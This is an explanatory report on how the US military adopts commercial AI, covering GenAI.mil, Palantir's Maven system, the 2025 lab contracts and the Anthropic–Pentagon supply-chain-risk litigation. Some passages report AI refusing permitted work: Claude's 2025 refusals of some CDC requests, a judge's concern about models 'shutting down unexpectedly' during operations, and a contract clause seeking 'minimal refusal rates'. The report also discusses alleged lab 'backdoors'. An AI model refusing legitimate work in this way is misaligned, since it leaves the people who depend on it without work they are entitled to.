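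The Commission's members knew adoption would be difficult, and wrote in the draft that "trying to employ AI is a slog even after the science is settled". The Pentagon kept much of its data in separate systems or threw it away, and it took months to reach data-sharing agreements that companies reached in hours or days. The members also thought purchasing rules drove suppliers away, and that it was "economically irrational" for many start-ups even to try for a contract.

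Bowne, the military lawyer, tested whether AI companies want the Pentagon as a customer. For his doctoral thesis, completed in 2023 and posted publicly in 2025, he surveyed business decision-makers at 111 commercial AI firms and then interviewed some of them about their reasons. About 76 per cent had a positive or very positive opinion of the Pentagon as a customer or potential customer, 16 per cent were neutral, and about 8 per cent had a negative opinion. Nearly three-quarters rated contributing to national security as very or extremely important.

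The firms were also asked what they looked for in a contract:

| Feature of the contract | Extremely important | Very important |
|---|---|---|
| Working with the end user during the contract | 68% | 26% |
| Discussing the problem with the customer before the award | 66% | 31% |
| Negotiating intellectual property rights | 57% | 25% |
| Quick award and funding | 55% | 31% |
| Freedom to revise the product along the way | 46% | 38% |

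Traditional defence contracts offer little flexibility. Officials usually write detailed requirements before they choose a supplier, and most of the clauses come from federal regulations. Bowne concludes that these rules are among the biggest obstacles for commercial AI firms. He recommends wider use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the rules. Under these agreements, a company can propose its own solution, build a prototype and negotiate who owns the results. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can order more without holding another competition.

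Bowne could not draw a random sample, because nobody has a complete list of such firms, and he warns against generalising from his results. More than three-quarters of the respondents had already done some defence work, and companies that refuse military contracts had less reason to answer. His results provide little evidence about the frontier labs, but their behaviour since then fits his main finding. In the summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted Pentagon contracts with the same ceiling as Anthropic's. For those labs, unwillingness to sell was a smaller obstacle than Verbruggen's argument might suggest, though a lab that agrees to sell a model may still refuse some uses of it.

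### GenAI.mil and the 2025 deadline

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, on 9 December 2025, about three weeks before the Commission's deadline. Google's Gemini was the first model available. Later that month the Pentagon announced that it would add xAI's Grok, and in February 2026 it announced that it would add OpenAI's ChatGPT. By then it reported about 1.1 million users, out of some three million service members, civilian employees and contractors.

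CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the platform went from order to launch in 54 days. Users have since built 100,000 custom agents (versions of a model set up for a particular task) and processed more than 11 million documents. The author worked on the project at Google, so had reason to be enthusiastic, but 54 days is very fast for a government that used to take months to agree on sharing data.

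The speed suggests a limit to Verbruggen's objection, which she made about weapons and before chatbots were in common use. An officer summarising a maintenance report needs much the same tool as an insurance clerk summarising a claim, so the Pentagon could offer commercial models for office work with few changes. At launch, staff could use GenAI.mil only for unclassified work, which excluded most intelligence analysis and operational planning. Eleven million documents among at least 1.1 million users also averages at most about ten each, and a count of documents doesn't show whether anyone made a better decision.

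By the Commission's definition, the Pentagon met only part of its goal. Many staff had access to AI software by the end of 2025, but readiness also required digital skills across the force and the use of AI in exercises and operations. The Commission had wanted the Pentagon to define the architecture of a joint warfighting network, which would carry data and AI applications between the services, by the end of 2021. Fujimoto and Benz note that in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still recommending that the Pentagon create a framework to guide investment in its joint command network and measure progress.

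The Commission's warning that America could lose its military advantage "within the next decade" runs to 2031, so it's too early to judge. It's also hard to prove wrong, because it applied only if the military adopted AI slowly. If the advantage survives, the Commission's members can say that the Pentagon heeded the warning. GenAI.mil shows that the Pentagon can adopt a commercial product quickly when the military task resembles a civilian one. But the companies that made the models on it still own them, and the Pentagon has to agree with those companies on how it may use them.

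## Who controls a military technology that a company owns?

The US government owned the atomic bomb, so no contractor could tell the armed forces how to use it. The Pentagon usually licenses frontier models instead, and the lab that made a model can attach conditions, change how the next version behaves, or stop supplying it.

### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to generate targets and other battlefield intelligence with AI, and Google was its main industry partner. A year later thousands of Google employees protested and the company withdrew. The project continued under Palantir, a data analytics company that quickly took over the contract, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026).

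Palantir's most important product so far is the Maven Smart System, a command platform that combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web to produce targeting recommendations. American forces have used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Taxpayers paid to develop both Maven and the atomic bomb. The government owns the bomb, but Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the United States and its allies.

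Maven uses language models from several labs as tools, and these have included Anthropic's Claude. Wildeford points out in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that Claude had ended up in the successor to the system Google abandoned.

### The contracts of July 2025

The public knew little about the terms of the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, until the news site The Intercept sued for the records. It received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the military's classified networks. The documents also describe company engineers working closely with the armed forces,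 so a lab can influence military use through its staff as well as the conditions it sets.

One document asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Labs train their models to refuse some requests, and a refusal at the wrong moment could endanger soldiers. Whether OpenAI agreed to the clause is in dispute. According to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), OpenAI said that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The clause is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but poor evidence that it got one.

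### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the military's classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version for national security users that the Pentagon began using in March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would kill without a person making the decision.

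In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

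The American military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made the disagreement worse. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court, the company raised concerns with Palantir about the role its technology had played. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that these concerns made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use of its technology in the operation.

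Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which the first would have labelled a danger to national security. Amodei refused on 26 February.

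On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal determination is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day, so some accounts date the designation to February and others to March. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, when he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

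The Pentagon bought too little from Anthropic to have much bargaining power as a customer. Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with the company was far more threatening. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job* points out that the ban could have stopped Amazon, a military contractor, from hosting Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

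### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, saying it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

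Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252, the law in her case, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic had kept the same two prohibitions for two years while the Pentagon gave it a high-level security clearance and praised its work. The Pentagon recorded no supply chain risk until the argument became public.

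The appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

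Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought "manipulate" covered only deliberate, deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

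The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the courts applied different laws, and the appeals court's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts do disagree about the government's motive. Lin thought it was retaliating against speech, while the appeals court thought it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The sequence of events supports the appeals court, since Hegseth had demanded a change to the contract by a deadline and acted when he didn't get it. Lin's explanation fits better with Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" and with a ban that covered business unrelated to defence.

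The judges also focused on different versions of Claude. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a copy once the military has it. Michael had warned of "backdoors", but the government largely abandoned that argument. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI models that "remain trapped in amber". Both points are correct, because a lab has little power over a copy the military already runs but a great deal over the next version.

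Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. A similar but much less serious problem occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix it. The Pentagon tests each new version before approving it, which should catch many such refusals, but testing doesn't oblige a lab to remove them.

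On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court decides.

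### How long it took to replace Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the military 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told reporters about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on the Maven Smart System had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

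Toh and Mullins were less sure, writing on 26 October that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems and that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. But the reports they link to for these claims are from March, soon after the order. Michael's account is six months newer and he had direct knowledge, so he is more likely to be right about Maven. However, he also wrote the memo that justified the designation, so he had a strong reason to describe the change as a success. He said soldiers preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he gave no measurements.

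By Michael's figures, the Pentagon took roughly half a year to replace the model, and Palantir's platform stayed in place throughout. This suggests that a military can change its language model more easily than the system that holds its data, at least while several labs offer comparable models.

### Who should set the limits?

Anthropic's argument for limits is partly technical. The company knows how its models fail, and, as Wildeford also argues, a contract that permits a use does not make the model reliable at it. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which no voter chose. More troubling, Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond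 its usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, though, the arrangement would have been unworkable in an emergency.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights. Michael told CBS that a single private company could not hold "the rules and the policies of the United States military". Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief for the government.

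Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted little that the military wanted to do. They would have mattered if a later secretary reversed that position or government lawyers took a broader view of what was lawful.

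Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. The Pentagon's argument about democratic control is a strong reason to change suppliers but a weaker reason to call the old one a security threat. The majority's best reason for going further was that contractors had built Claude into their own products, and checking every use would have been slow and expensive. Even Lawfare, which thought the government's actions had serious legal problems, agreed that Claude raised real concerns about a supplier's reliability.

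Toh and Mullins think the argument over Anthropic's limits misses a larger problem, the military's dependence on companies. During the Second World War, government planners set the terms on which industry made weapons. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly outsourced development and lost much of its ability to build and maintain systems itself, or to manage the contractors that did. In their view, replacing Anthropic with OpenAI only changes which company the military depends on. The evidence from Maven supports their argument, because the government paid for the platform and still has to license it.

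### Possible remedies

| Remedy | Who would own the technology? | Cost to the government | Access to the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | The companies | Testing and connecting several models | Good, except for labs that refuse or that the Pentagon excludes |
| More in-house capacity | The government, for data systems; the labs, for frontier models | Specialist staff and high initial spending | Much as now, if it still licenses models |
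| A law on permitted uses | The companies | Little | Possibly better, if the law reassures reluctant labs |
| Legal compulsion | The companies | Little at first, but lawsuits are likely | Today's models, with less willing help on later ones |
| A state-led or public-private project | The government, alone or with partners | Up to hundreds of billions of dollars | Guaranteed for the project's own models, which might not be the best |

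The Pentagon has chosen to use several suppliers. Michael called its earlier reliance on one model a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because the leading lab can change from month to month. That is also a reason not to exclude a lab permanently. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. By June other agencies were asking for it too, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

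Having several suppliers helps the Pentagon only if they don't all refuse the same thing. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and Google's employees had earlier forced the company to withdraw from Maven. For now, though, the ruling of 25 September gives both companies a strong reason to agree to the Pentagon's terms.

Toh and Mullins would start with in-house control of data, even at some loss of efficiency, and would still buy commercial technology. In-house control wouldn't stop a lab from withdrawing its model, but it would make the model easier to replace. Better government software might also help the military get more from the models it has. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, largely because GenAI.mil didn't connect to email and other software. Recruiting the engineers would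 be hard because the labs pay much more.

Legislation would most directly address who decides how the military may use AI. The UnPopulist complains that Anthropic was doing a job that belongs to Congress. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, while Anthropic's terms cover only Claude. It would also answer the objection that a company was making military policy. Passing such a law would be politically difficult because the government that wants "all lawful uses" would have to accept a narrower definition of lawful. A law written now might also fit later models badly.

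Hegseth threatened compulsion and then dropped the threat. Belfield notes that the Defense Production Act mainly requires companies to fill government orders before other orders, and gives the government less power to direct them in other ways. The government could perhaps use the act to obtain an existing model, but making a lab train a new one with different behaviour would be harder, because the work depends on researchers who can resign.

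A national project on the nuclear model would give the state the most control. Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet fierce legal opposition. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The national project ranks first for security but last for avoiding misuse, because it would concentrate so much power in one government. An allied public-private project ranks first on five qualities and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. Still, they reflect a danger of public ownership that Anthropic's supporters would recognise, since a government that owned an AI model could use it for surveillance without asking anyone outside government.

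Belfield's preferred project resembles the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States has first access. The US government would make most of the decisions, while companies could profit and would have a right to be consulted. Because the companies could also leave, the government would have less control over frontier AI than it had over the atomic bomb.
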